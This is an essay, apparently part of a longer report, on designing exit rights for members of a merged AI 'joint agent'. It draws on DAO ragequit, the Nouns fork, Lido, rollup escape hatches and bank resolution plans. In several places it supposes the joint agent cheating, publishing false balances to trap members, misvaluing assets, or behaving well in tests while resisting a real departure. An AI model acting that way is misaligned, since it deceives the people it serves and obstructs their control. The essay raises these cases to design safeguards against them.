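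Parity had left this program without an owner, so anyone could claim it. The user did, and then triggered a function that deleted it. That froze 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly 150 million dollars. The owners still had all their keys, but even if all of them had signed the same withdrawal, the program needed to carry it out no longer existed. The following spring, developers proposed changing Ethereum's rules to restore the program. Too many people objected, partly because they didn't want the network to reverse the effects of faulty code.

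The wallets' designers had thought carefully about how many owners should approve a payment, but the shared program let one outsider block every payment, and no owner could exit without it. A Lightning settlement needs only the basic rules of Bitcoin, so it would still work if the company that wrote the channel software disappeared. Chloe's exit should likewise not depend on a component that the joint agent or the other members can delete.

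The freeze also shows why a stop should be reversible. A mistaken stop that lasts two days is a nuisance, but few groups would accept an 18 percent chance each year of a mistake that could permanently destroy the joint agent.

### Holdouts

A member with a veto can demand payment for not using it. Suppose the joint agent earns 15 units a year, which the members divide in proportion to their stakes, so Ana and Ben together get 12 and Chloe gets 3. Without Chloe, Ana and Ben would earn 11. They would lose 1 unit a year if she left, so she can't expect more than 1 extra unit a year for staying. If she can freeze the whole pool and they have no exit, she can threaten all 12 units of their yearly income and the 80 units they put in.

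Her own 20 units would be frozen too, which makes the threat less credible, but she may be richer or more stubborn than the others. In a group of ten, several members could try the same thing. If all ten each demand a fifth of the gain from merging, their demands add up to twice that gain, and the merger collapses even though everybody would prefer it to continue.

An outsider can exploit a veto as well. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers that wanted a weak Poland bribed deputies to do it. A rival who wants to paralyse a joint agent with ten veto holders needs to bribe or hack only one of them.

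If Ana and Ben have exits of their own, Chloe's veto is worth much less, because they can leave with their money and start again without her. Pre-signed settlements therefore also protect the majority. The members can reduce the remaining power of a holdout by requiring fewer signatures and adding delays. For a group of three, a reasonable arrangement might be:

| Action | Who has to approve | Limit |
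|---|---|---|
| Routine trades | Two of three, by monthly mandate | Maximum size per trade |
| Large or unusual trades | Two of three | Two weeks' notice |
| Changes to the exit terms | All three | None |
| Stopping the agent | Any one | One week |
| Leaving | Any one, since the others have already signed | Dispute window |

Under these rules, Chloe can't veto a large trade, but she has two weeks to persuade Ben or leave before it happens. The notice period has to be longer than leaving takes, including any dispute window. If her exit takes a month, two weeks' notice of a ruinous trade won't let her leave in time.

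Delays can also do harm, because an opportunity may disappear within two weeks and other traders may hear about the plan. It makes sense to reserve long notice periods for trades that could seriously damage a member's stake. All three members should still have to approve changes to the exit terms, because otherwise Ana and Ben could vote to extend the dispute window to ten years. Chloe might then refuse a sensible correction to get paid for her signature, but the old terms would remain in force and the others could still leave under them.

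The members also need to prevent anyone from using repeated stops as a veto. If Chloe repeatedly stops the agent for a week and then lets it run for a day, she can keep it idle for most of the year. They could agree that a second stop by the same member within six months also starts that member's departure.

### Copies outside the scheme

Splitting a key doesn't restrict the use of unencrypted copies that already exist. Suppose the members trained the joint model on Ana's computers and only then encrypted it and divided the key. If Ana kept the original, she can run it alone, and neither Chloe's veto nor her stop affects it. The enclave's signed hash shows only which software is running inside the enclave, so the other members can't use it to detect a copy running on another machine.

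Divided signing keys work better because the bank checks the joint signature each time, so Ana's copy can't spend the pool's money, however capable it is. But the copy could still use its knowledge to advise Ana on her private trades, or to imitate the joint agent in emails to people who don't check signatures.

To avoid leaving a stray copy of the model, the members have to split it before it has learned anything valuable. They could start from a public base model and do all joint training inside enclaves. Asad and Grunseid found that this kind of training was 10 to 13 percent slower than ordinary training on eight graphics chips. With Long and colleagues' method, the training itself took only 1.6 percent longer, but no member could take the model with them when they left.

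Even then, Ana could ask the joint agent thousands of questions and train her own model on the answers. The members can log and limit each other's questions, but a member with a legitimate reason to ask many will always learn something that withholding a key cannot erase.

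## Paying out a member's share, and what happens when many leave

Chloe could still be badly off if her money stays in the pool, even with her old agent running again and the joint agent's authority revoked. Her agent earned 2 units a year because it had 20 units to manage. With 12 units it would earn perhaps 1.2, and with none it would earn nothing.

The payout is what a departing member receives from the pooled assets. If the whole pool is cash, she can take her fifth. But a joint agent will probably put some of the money into things that nobody can divide or sell quickly.

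### Who bears the loss

Suppose 60 of the pool's 100 units are in liquid assets, such as cash and widely traded shares, and 40 are in a joint project. The project needs at least two members to run properly, and is worth only 20 if one member runs it alone. Chloe leaves first, followed by Ben.

| Payout rule | Chloe ends with | Ben ends with | Ana ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full book value in cash | 20 | 30 | 30 |
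| Share of the liquid assets only | 12 | 18 | 50 |
| Share of the liquid assets, plus a continuing share of the project | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Every row adds up to 80, because the project loses 20 units of value when Ana is left alone with it. Payout rules determine who bears that loss, but none can prevent it.

Under the first rule, Chloe and Ben take 50 of the 60 liquid units. This leaves Ana with 10 units of cash and a project worth 20, so her stake falls from 50 to 30. If Ana expects this and leaves first, she takes 50 and leaves 10 units of cash for Ben and Chloe, whose stakes add up to 50. So each of them has a reason to leave before the others, even if all three would rather stay.

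Under the second rule, nobody gains by leaving first, but Chloe forfeits 8 units. If she is the only one to leave, Ana and Ben split those 8 units, which gives them a motive to make the merger unpleasant for her.

The third rule removes both problems. If only Chloe leaves, she gets 12 units at once and keeps a share of the project worth 8. If Ben follows her, everyone loses the same 20 percent. But Chloe still depends on the members who stay. Ana could run the project carelessly or pay herself a large management fee.

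### Runs

Under the first rule, Ana is in much the same position as a bank's depositors. In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model in which a bank lends money for long periods but lets depositors withdraw whenever they like. If only the people who need cash withdraw it, the bank can pay everyone. But if the others expect a rush, they should withdraw too, because the bank will have to sell its loans at a loss and the last in line will get nothing. The expectation of a rush or of calm can therefore be self-fulfilling, even when the loans are good.

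As in the model, a merger that pays full book value has a pool containing something that loses value when people withdraw early, and it pays fixed amounts to whoever asks first. The other two rules in the table don't pay fixed amounts this way, so they remove the reason to rush to withdraw before others.

Other assumptions fit less well. The depositors in the model can't make agreements with one another, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe can talk. A merger with a thousand members would be closer to a bank, and if the members' agents watch for departures and respond automatically, a run could be over before any principal hears about it. In the model, a departure also isn't evidence about the quality of the bank's loans. But Chloe may be leaving because she has caught the joint agent cheating, in which case Ben is right to follow her.

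The model's remedies are also hard to apply to joint agents. A government can insure deposits, but nobody insures stakes in a joint agent. A bank can stop paying out once withdrawals exceed a certain level, but doing the same in a merger would cancel the exit guarantee just when members most want to use it.

### Ragequit

Some organisations have written payout rules into software and used them with real money. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money in a program on a blockchain and votes on how to spend it. The program carries out the decisions, so no treasurer can refuse to pay a member who leaves.

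Moloch DAO introduced ragequit, which lets members leave with their share before a decision they dislike takes effect. It works as follows, according to Gitcoin and DAOhaus.

1. A person contributes money and, if the members approve, receives shares in return.
2. A member proposes to spend some of the treasury, and the members vote, with one vote per share.
3. If the proposal passes, a grace period begins before the program pays out anything.
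4. During the grace period, a member who objects can destroy her shares and take the same proportion of the treasury.
5. The program then carries out the proposal with what is left.

In a contract of this type that Consensys (2020) audited, the vote and the grace period each lasted seven days by default. Suppose Chloe's share is 20 of the pool's 100 units, and Ana and Ben vote to spend 50 units on a venture she considers worthless. If she stays, she bears 10 units of the cost. If she leaves during the grace period, she takes her full 20 units and the others pay for the venture.

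The original code also stops a member who votes for a proposal from leaving until the program has processed it, so Ben can't vote to spend everybody's money and then withdraw his own. If so many members leave that fewer than a third of the shares remain, the proposal fails. *Baal*, a later version of the program, processes proposals in the order members submitted them, which helps members see which decisions they would escape by leaving.

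Chloe needs nobody's consent for any of this, but she has to notice the proposal within the week, and she may not if the joint agent is her only source of news about the pool. The payout also covers only the main treasury. According to DAOhaus, a Moloch DAO can hold other money in separate vaults, which ragequit doesn't pay out. A majority would have to propose moving treasury money into a vault before doing so, which would give objectors time to leave.

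### The Nouns fork

The largest test of such an exit came in September 2023, at Nouns DAO. The DAO auctions one token, called a Noun, every day and puts the winning bid into its treasury. Each Noun is a unique cartoon picture that carries one vote. The DAO spent freely, including about $42,000 on a global pizza party.

*Introducing Nouns Fork* (Nouns, 2023) described how members who objected could leave by putting their tokens in escrow. Once holders of 20 percent of the tokens had done so, anyone could start a fork, which split off a new DAO with a proportional part of the treasury. Other members then had several days to join, and the old DAO couldn't carry out any proposals during that time. In the new DAO, each member could ragequit alone. The designers chose a threshold because they wanted forks to be rare and feared "potential financial abuse" of an individual right to leave.

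By 9 September, holders of 25 percent of the tokens had joined the fork, according to CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023). When the fork took effect on 15 September, 472 Nouns left, a figure that *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2026) confirms from blockchain records. CoinDesk's figures for the treasury and the value of one token imply that about 839 Nouns were in circulation, so 56 percent of them left.

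The members who left in the first Nouns DAO fork took about 16,750 ether, or 35.5 per token, worth more than $27 million at the time. Three days later, only 7,700 ether remained in the new DAO, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. When a second fork began some weeks later, less than 1,000 was left (Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again*). Almost none of the departing members wanted to rebuild Nouns with a different spending policy.

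The fork grew because the payout was more than the tokens cost to buy. In mid-August, people could buy a Noun for less than 30 ether, and anyone who did so and redeemed it for 35.5 made a profit of at least 18 percent in about a month. This was not a run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense, because everyone who joined got the same amount per token, whatever day they joined, and those who stayed kept the same amount per token too.

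It is harder to tell how many of the 472 tokens belonged to arbitrageurs, buyers who only wanted the payout. *The Nouns Arb Game*, which the fork's developers wrote 53 days afterwards, says that arbitrageurs had won the auctions for most of 2023. With one auction a day, the DAO could have sold about 250 Nouns that year before the fork. If arbitrageurs won more than half of these, kept them and joined the fork, they held roughly a quarter to a half of the tokens that left, plus any they bought from other holders.

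Members also had a real disagreement over spending. Fernau, in *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork*, reports that many of those leaving objected to proposals to spend millions of dollars on a single digital picture. Lloyd and colleagues looked for factions in the voting records. In the votes on the last 44 proposals before the fork, 90 percent of the addresses that later joined a Nouns fork fell into one voting group, compared with 47 percent when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

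We can't tell from the votes which people disliked the spending and which had bought tokens to cash them in. *The Nouns Arb Game* notes that arbitrageurs had also opposed most spending proposals before the fork, since every payment reduced what they would receive.

A few large holders also had a lot of influence. Fernau counted 294 redemptions in the first days, and five people made 152 of them. One member who stayed estimated that two thirds of the original holders had stayed too, although most of the tokens had left.

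There had been three forks by July 2024. The treasury fell from 55 million dollars in May 2023 to about 6 million by March 2025, though ordinary spending accounts for some of the decline.

### Stopping speculators without trapping members

Eschenbaum and Greber (2025), in *Repeated Auctions with Speculators*, modelled the Nouns auctions to see which rules would keep arbitrageurs out. An arbitrageur compares the price of a token with what it will pay later. If the treasury will hold $S$ when members leave, there are $N$ tokens, and she has to wait $w$ periods, the token is worth

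$$V = \delta^{w}\,\frac{S}{N}$$

to her now, where $\delta$ is what one unit in the next period is worth today. Eschenbaum and Greber's simulations used 0.95. At that rate, a payout of 35.5 is worth 30.4 if she has to wait three periods, so a price of 30 is a bargain. If she has to wait four, it is worth 28.9 and she won't buy.

A delay or an exit fee therefore works. A fee of 25 percent would cut the payout from 35.5 to 26.6. But both measures hurt genuine members just as much. *Heal Noun O'Clock* (2024), a DAO-funded study of exit rules, adds that members might hesitate to leave during a hostile takeover if the value of their payout could change for months before they received it.

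Another option is to pay people no more than they put in. Eschenbaum and Greber proved that arbitrageurs then never bid, because they can't make a profit. This rule would be harsh on Chloe. If the pool grew from 100 units to 150, she would leave with 20 instead of 30, and lose 10 units she had helped to earn. The longer and more successful the merger, the more she would lose by leaving.

Eschenbaum and Greber also found that a DAO can deter arbitrageurs by committing to spend its treasury fast enough. This suggests that members shouldn't keep more money in the pool than the joint agent can use.

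Ana, Ben and Chloe can protect themselves more simply by deciding who may join. The Nouns exit was open to abuse because the DAO sold memberships to the highest bidder, and holders could resell them to anyone. Moloch's members, by contrast, vote on every newcomer. If stakes in a joint agent aren't for sale, the members can pay full shares without attracting people who join only to collect a payout.

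They can then also do without a threshold. A 20 percent threshold would let Chloe leave alone, but a member with 5 percent would have to find allies, and so would need other people's consent. The Nouns designers saw this problem. If 140 tokens left in a fork and the holders of 130 ganged up on the holders of the other 10, that minority could never reach the threshold again, so the new DAO allowed individual exits.

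### Lido's growing delay

Lido lets people pool their ether to earn income from staking, which means locking it up to help secure the Ethereum blockchain. Depositors get tokens called stETH as receipts. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works, so they could change the rules against the depositors' interests.

Lido already waited a few days before carrying out decisions, but that wasn't long enough for depositors to leave first, because the queue to withdraw staked ether can take several days to clear (CoinDesk, 2025). Lido therefore introduced dual governance, which lengthens the delay as more depositors object. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, depositors object by placing their stETH in escrow. Once the escrow holds 1 percent of all stETH, decisions wait for 5 to 45 days. At 10 percent, Lido can't carry out any decisions until every objector in the escrow has withdrawn.

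Before that point, the LDO holders can cancel the decision, or the depositors can take back their stETH and stay.

A fixed notice period fails when leaving takes longer than the notice. Under Lido's rule, a large trade that Chloe objected to would wait until she had left, however slow her bank was. But this lets a determined minority hold up everyone else's business for as long as its own exit takes.

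LDO holders approved the system in a vote that ended on 30 June 2025, but nobody seems to have reported objectors reaching either threshold. Lloyd and colleagues found that votes at Lido were nearly unanimous up to May 2025, so there may have been little to object to. But those votes came from LDO holders, and their approval doesn't show what the depositors thought.

### When the exit itself is too narrow

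Even with a fair rule and enough money, members may be unable to all leave at once. Blockchain scaling systems called rollups have this problem. A rollup processes its users' payments cheaply on its own computers and regularly posts a short fingerprint of everyone's balances to a main chain such as Ethereum. If the operator stops working, users may lose access to their money.

*A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (Figueira, Derka et al., 2025) proposes an emergency exit that opens automatically when the operator has been silent for a set time. A user then submits a Merkle proof to the main chain, a short series of hashes connecting her balance to the last fingerprint. In a simple version with a million accounts, she needs about 20 hashes, because doubling one 20 times gives about a million. If a program on the rollup was holding her assets, additional programs work out what belongs to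 her.

A mass exit sends all of a rollup's users back to the main chain, which they left because it was too slow and expensive for all of them. Lightning channels would have the same problem if most of them closed in one week. Reliable estimates of how long a mass exit would take are scarce, but a rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose the main chain can handle 15 simple transactions a second and a million people want to leave. If each exit takes one transaction, they need about 18.5 hours, provided nobody else uses the chain. If each exit takes up as much room as ten simple transactions, they need nearly eight days. Fees would rise in the meantime, so people with small balances might find that leaving cost more than they had.

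Joint agents have bottlenecks of their own. If a hundred members leave in the same week, they may need the same custodians to release their snapshots, the same bank to change its authorisations, and rented computers on which to restart their agents. An exit that takes three days for one member could take months for the last of the hundred. Custodians and banks should therefore say in advance how many departures they can handle in a week, and the delays in the charter should allow for more than one departure at a time.

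The silent-operator trigger would also work for a merger. If the joint agent fails to publish a signed statement of each member's balance for, say, ten days, a custodian bank could pay out the liquid assets according to the last statement, without deciding who was at fault.

### Notice periods, queues, fees and payment in kind

A notice period for leavers mainly protects those who stay. If Chloe gives three months' notice, the joint agent can sell assets at a good price and Ben can learn her part of the project. But while she waits, Chloe loses income and remains exposed to the joint agent. Members also need a notice period for large decisions, like Moloch's grace period, to protect those who leave.

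A queue protects the pool from having to sell everything at once. But if it pays people in order, those who leave early still have an advantage, and a visible queue may alarm members as it grows. It is fairer to treat everyone who gives notice in the same month as leaving together, as the Nouns fork did with everyone who joined during its open period. If Ben and Chloe both give notice in March, the members know that Ana will have to run the project alone, so they value the pool at 80 units and pay everyone 80 percent, which is 24 for Ben and 16 for Chloe. The 60 units of liquid assets cover this, and Ana keeps the project and the remaining 20 in cash, for a total of 40.

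An exit fee protects those who stay from the costs of a departure, such as legal fees and the expense of moving accounts, and should be no higher than those costs. If Chloe had to give up half of her stake, her agent would have only 10 units to manage, and the guarantee would mean little. If Ana and Ben kept the fee, they would profit from driving her out. *Heal Noun O'Clock* also warns that a fee left in the old DAO raises the amount per token, which makes the next fork more attractive.

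Payment in kind, meaning a share of the assets themselves, protects both sides from a wrong valuation. If Chloe receives a fifth of each shareholding when she leaves, nobody has to agree on what the shares are worth. This is valuable when the joint agent does the accounts, since it may have reasons to make the project look worthless that day.

For this pool, I would pay Chloe her 12 units of liquid assets within days, so that her agent can start working, and the rest after six months, at whatever the project is worth then. If Ben leaves in the meantime, she gets 4 more units instead of 8, so she gains nothing by leaving just before him. She also depends on how Ana runs the project for only those six months.

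### Assets that nobody can divide

All of these organisations hold mostly money, and their members hold tokens, so a program can pay out exactly 20 percent of a treasury. But in their first version, the Nouns designers couldn't find a fair way to divide the treasury's collection of unique pictures, so the old DAO kept them all. Members who left a DAO also didn't have to recover an ability to act, because they could run their own affairs both before and after leaving.

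A joint agent's most valuable possession may be a trained model, a trading licence, or ten years of good relations with a supplier. If Chloe leaves, she can't take a fifth of a licence. She could take a complete copy of the model, but a trading strategy that earns 6 units a year for one user may earn almost nothing once three rivals use it, so giving everyone a copy could destroy most of the value they are dividing.

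For each such asset, the members could agree that one of them keeps it and pays the others. An auction would set the price, but it favours the richest members. If the licence is worth 30 units to Chloe and 25 to Ana, Chloe should have it, but she can't outbid Ana if she has only 12 units in cash. She would need time to pay or a loan secured on the licence.

Some capabilities exist only because the members work together. If Ana's agent trades well only with research from Chloe's agent, neither member can keep that ability after they separate, and they can't auction it. Chloe could agree to keep selling her research to Ana for a year after leaving, which would give both time to find a replacement.

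## Combining the designs and rehearsing an exit

No single design gives Chloe back her agent, assets and authority, so Ana, Ben and Chloe have to combine several and test the combination before anyone needs it.

### One layered design

Suppose they choose a federation, which leaves each member with a running agent. The agents share a language model with detachable modules on a public base, and its shared parts stay frozen so that any module can be removed cleanly. Each member keeps her goals, notes and full history in her own files. Any three of five custodians can release the key to her snapshots a week after she asks in person. The bank accepts orders on the pool only if two of the three members sign them. Each member also has signed instructions, renewed monthly, that she alone can activate to withdraw her liquid assets.

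The layers partly back each other up. If Chloe's live agent has grown dependent on the others, she can use a snapshot. If the snapshot is too old, she can load its memory into a newer model. If the custodians fail her, she still has the live agent. But nothing backs up the bank, so the members might divide the pool between two banks.

### Chloe's exit, step by step

1. On day 1, Chloe stops new joint commitments. She gives notice in person to the bank and a custodian, and uses her right to stop the joint agent for a week. Otherwise it could sign a lease in her name while she dealt with everything else.
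2. Within the same hour, she revokes the joint agent's authority, using letters that she prepared in advance for every bank, broker and supplier. Ana and Ben can still sign for the pool without her, so her instructions move her 12 units of liquid assets into an account that the joint key can't reach. The bank locks this account, even against Chloe's own agent.
3. From day 1 to day 12, she recovers and tests her snapshot. The custodians take a week to release the key. Her helpers then start the copy without any live passwords, and give it old decisions to repeat and a practice account to manage. They compare it with her live agent and with a newer model that has her files, and she picks the best.
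4. On days 13 and 14, she detaches her agent and her module. The agents finish or hand over their joint tasks first, because removing a module can change how the joint model behaves halfway through a trade.
5. From day 15, she gets the use of her money. The bank unlocks 1 unit for a few days and then the other 11. Her share of the joint project follows after six months.

The order of the last three steps protects her from having money but no competent agent. Leaving twelve units idle costs her about 0.02 units a week in lost earnings, while an untested agent could lose far more in an afternoon.

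### Failures that appear only in combination

Chloe's exit is complete only if the revocation, the agent and the payout all work. If each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 86 percent of the time. A snapshot gives her a second source for the agent. If her live agent and her snapshot each fail 5 percent of the time, also independently, both fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance of a complete exit rises to 90 percent.

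As with the custodians, a common cause can undo much of this. Suppose one cloud provider stores all the custodians' key shares, runs the joint agent and rents out the computers on which Chloe plans to restart her copy. An outage there would stop the joint agent, make the key unavailable and leave her nowhere to run the copy.

The members can look for such causes by listing everything that each step of the exit depends on, and checking whether anything appears twice.

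| Apparently separate parts | What they might share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Five custodians | One cloud provider | Some shares on paper, in different countries |
| Live agent and snapshot | A closed model that its developer can withdraw | Open weights, stored with the snapshot |
| The bank's and custodians' identity checks | Chloe's phone number | Requests in person |
| Joint agent's accounts and Chloe's payout statement | The same figures | A valuation from the bank's own records |

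Another danger is that the joint agent controls the exit trigger. The members might agree that the bank pays everyone out if the joint agent publishes no balances for ten days, but the agent could keep the members in by publishing false balances. If a second stop by the same member within six months starts her departure, anyone who can forge two stops in Chloe's name can expel her, perhaps in a month when the project looks worthless. Every trigger should therefore depend on something the joint agent can't produce, such as the bank's own records or a visit from Chloe.

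Chloe should test her snapshot regularly, but a request that opens the escrow also starts her departure. The members therefore need a separate procedure for tests, in which the custodians supply their key shares to an inspected computer with no network connection, and the members watch someone wipe the computer afterwards.

Delays add up too. The custodians take a week, testing takes five days and detaching takes two, which is exactly the two weeks' notice that members get of a large trade. If the custodians are a day late, Chloe is still a member when the trade happens. Moving her 12 units of liquid assets on the first day protects them, but not the 8 units in the project.

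### When a guarantee is worth its cost

Custodians charge fees, separate agents duplicate work, and signatures slow down trades. Let $p$ be the chance that Chloe leaves in a given year, $L_0$ her loss from leaving without a guarantee, and $L_1$ her loss from leaving with one. A guarantee that costs her $c$ a year is worth having when

$$p(L_0 - L_1) > c.$$

Suppose $p$ is 5 percent. Without a guarantee, Chloe loses her whole stake, so $L_0$ is 20. With one, she might lose 6 units, made up of 4 on the project if Ben leaves soon after her, 1 in missed earnings, and 1 in fees and computers. The guarantee is then worth 0.05 × (20 − 6) = 0.7 units a year.

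Chloe's share of the surplus from merging is 1 unit a year. Without a guarantee, her expected loss from leaving is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so on average she gains nothing from the merger. With a guarantee, she gains 1 − 0.05 × 6 − $c$, or 0.7 − $c$, where $c$ is her share of the guarantee's cost, so she benefits only if $c$ is below 0.7. If the guarantee lowers the joint agent's earnings from 15 to 13, her fifth of the cost is 0.4 and she gains 0.3.

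Both calculations give a limit of 0.7 only because merging without a guarantee breaks even at 5 percent. At other rates, the two limits differ. If $c$ is above $p(20 - L_1)$, Chloe would do better to merge without the guarantee, and if it is above $1 - pL_1$, she would do better to stay out of the merger. The table gives the lower of the two limits, which is the most she should pay each year.

| Yearly chance of leaving | $L_1$ = 2 | $L_1$ = 6 | $L_1$ = 12 |
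|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | Stay out |
| 20% | 0.60 | Stay out | Stay out |

A member who will almost certainly stay shouldn't give up much for a way out, while one who will probably leave within a few years needs a very good one for merging to be worthwhile. The rule somewhat undervalues guarantees because it leaves out the better terms Chloe can get by being able to leave. But easy exit also weakens members' commitment to one another, since few people will spend years adapting to a partner who could leave next month.

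$L_1$ also depends on whether the guarantee works. If Chloe's exit goes to plan 80 percent of the time and otherwise fails completely, her average loss is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8, and the guarantee is worth only 0.56 a year. She can't tell which figure applies to her without testing the guarantee.

### How banks prepare to come apart

Banks have the most experience of this kind of preparation. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments wanted to be able to let a large bank fail without causing a panic. US law now requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and without serious harm to the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans.

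The banks also have to change their structure. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) noted in a letter to Goldman Sachs that the bank considers resolution when it sets up legal entities and has identified parts it could sell, transfer or wind down.

Britain went further with ring-fencing. Since 2019, large banks there have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits and payments in a separate legal entity with its own board and capital. This entity can't do most kinds of investment banking, and has to deal with the rest of the group much as it would with an outside company. The aim is to let people keep using their accounts if the investment bank collapses. The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed the ring-fence in 2011, estimated that its reforms, including higher capital requirements, would cost UK banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year. The separation itself accounts for only part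 of that.

A ring-fence resembles a federation because its parts already operate separately from day to day. A living will mostly describes a separation that hasn't happened yet, so it is cheaper but harder to trust.

### What regulators found when they tested the plans

In June 2024, the agencies reported weaknesses in the resolution plans of four of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase (Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review for largest and most complex banks* (2024)). They call a weakness a shortcoming if it raises questions about whether a plan is feasible, and a deficiency if it could undermine the plan. The FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan, but the Federal Reserve found only a shortcoming, and under their rules the milder finding applied.

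All four weaknesses involved derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A large bank has huge numbers of them with many parties, and has to close or transfer them as it winds down.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC tested Goldman Sachs and Citigroup by changing the assumptions in their plans. Each bank had to simulate closing its derivatives under the new conditions, first quickly (the "fast run") and then again after checking its figures (the "slow run"). Goldman Sachs couldn't sort its contracts finely enough to estimate how long exiting them would take or what it would cost. Its plan assumed that other firms would take over all the positions at the end. Citigroup's tools couldn't incorporate the new scenario, and unreliable data contributed to materially wrong estimates of the capital and cash it would need, according to the agencies' letter to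 the bank (Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024)).

Both banks did better at tasks that were part of their daily work. They already managed collateral, the assets that secure a debt, and could still do so when the agencies changed the conditions. This is a good argument for the regular weeks in which Chloe's agent does all its own research and trading.

Goldman Sachs had also let a legal filing lapse. The filing protected a claim on collateral, and without it, parts of an agreement to supply capital and cash in a crisis might have failed. Chloe's signed instructions could become useless in the same way if someone forgot to renew them.

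The banks later fixed the problems with derivatives. In May 2026, the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking organizations* (2026)). This shows that testing can improve plans, but none of these plans has been used in a real failure.

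Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, abstained from the FDIC's vote on the 2026 findings. He said in a statement that the failure of a global bank would "almost certainly not" follow its plan (OCC (2026)). He also said that regulators had gone from requiring plans to requiring capabilities, and then to requiring assurance that the capabilities work. He considered the burden too great for the value, though he gave no figure for either. A month later, he argued that the FDIC should spend its resources on its ability to carry out a resolution instead of on planning as a compliance exercise (OCC (2026)).

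The FDIC has moved in that direction with its plans for insured banks, which are separate from those for their parent companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the FDIC's proposal would drop more than half of the required content and favour practical information over strategy. Chloe's exit file should probably do the same. A current list of accounts, contacts and obligations will help her whatever goes wrong, while a detailed exit scenario will help only if events follow it.

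### Why the Swiss didn't use Credit Suisse's plan

Credit Suisse is the only global bank that has come close to using its resolution plan. Its clients lost confidence after years of scandals and management errors and withdrew so much money that the bank faced immediate insolvency in mid-March 2023, according to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023). Months earlier, FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*, 2023).

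FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had cut the time for preparing the Credit Suisse plan from between seven and ten days to five, and the plan was ready on Sunday 19 March. It would have wiped out the shareholders, converted about 57 billion francs of bonds into new shares and replaced the management. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that the bank would have opened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

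They had several reasons. Some US banks had just failed, and Swiss officials feared that imposing losses on bondholders could set off a wider crisis. US investors held some of the bonds, so converting the bonds into shares would have required either registration with the US securities regulator, which takes longer than a weekend, or an exemption, which the regulator doesn't confirm in advance. FINMA also doubted that the conversion would restore clients' trust quickly. The plan would have helped most with a shortage of capital, but Credit Suisse still had enough capital and was short of confidence and cash.

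The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a review for the Swiss finance ministry, suggests that the plan may also have been too inflexible. FINMA had prepared to recapitalise the bank as a whole. Moving the bank's business to a temporary "bridge bank" might have left more time to reduce the legal risks or sell parts of the business. The review adds that FINMA could formally start a resolution alone, but only the central bank could provide the extra cash needed. That gave the central bank a veto in practice, although it didn't threaten to use it. Chloe could have the same problem if her contract let her leave at any time but only Ana could lend her the money to restart.

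Whether the plan would have worked is still disputed. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the episode showed the framework to be sound, because the Swiss had an alternative they could have carried out, but the Board has a stake in the answer because it sets the international standard for such plans. The expert group called it an open question, though most of the people it interviewed thought the risks surmountable. The plan's readiness on paper is weak evidence that it would have worked, since FINMA admitted that some of the bank's recovery measures, which FINMA had approved, didn't work as planned in the crisis (Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*).

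After a decade of preparing for an orderly failure, the Swiss authorities chose a merger. It calmed the markets, but Switzerland now has only one global bank, and no Swiss rival could take it over in the next crisis. A member who wants to leave a troubled joint agent may be similarly tempted to join another one, because that could be quicker than restarting an old agent.

### What an exit rehearsal should measure

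Chloe can borrow the fast run and the slow run. Someone independent changes an assumption in her plan, for example that Ben leaves in the same week or that a developer has withdrawn her agent's model. In the fast run, her helpers have one day to estimate her payout, list her obligations and say when her agent will be working. In the slow run, they have two weeks to check those answers. If the first answers were badly wrong, she shouldn't rely on similarly quick ones in a real emergency.

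The rest of the rehearsal should measure results, not just confirm that the documents exist. Nobody has set standards for this, so the pass marks here are only suggestions.

| What to measure | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from notice to the end of the old authority, and to the restored agent's first practice trade | One day, two weeks |
| Agent | Results on stored decisions and standard tasks | Close to her live agent's |
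| Authority | Small orders to every bank and broker with revoked test credentials | All refused |
| Obligations | Joint agent's list against records from banks and suppliers | Nothing important missing |
| Payout | Two separate valuations | Within 5 percent |
| Independence | Number of steps that needed help from Ana, Ben or the joint agent | None |
| Those who stay | Ana's and Ben's results without her, as in the removal test | No worse than before the merger |

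The independence score matters most if the exit is hostile. A joint agent might cooperate in a test but resist a real departure, so the helpers should work without it and, if possible, without telling it beforehand. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't choose the scenario or judge the results.

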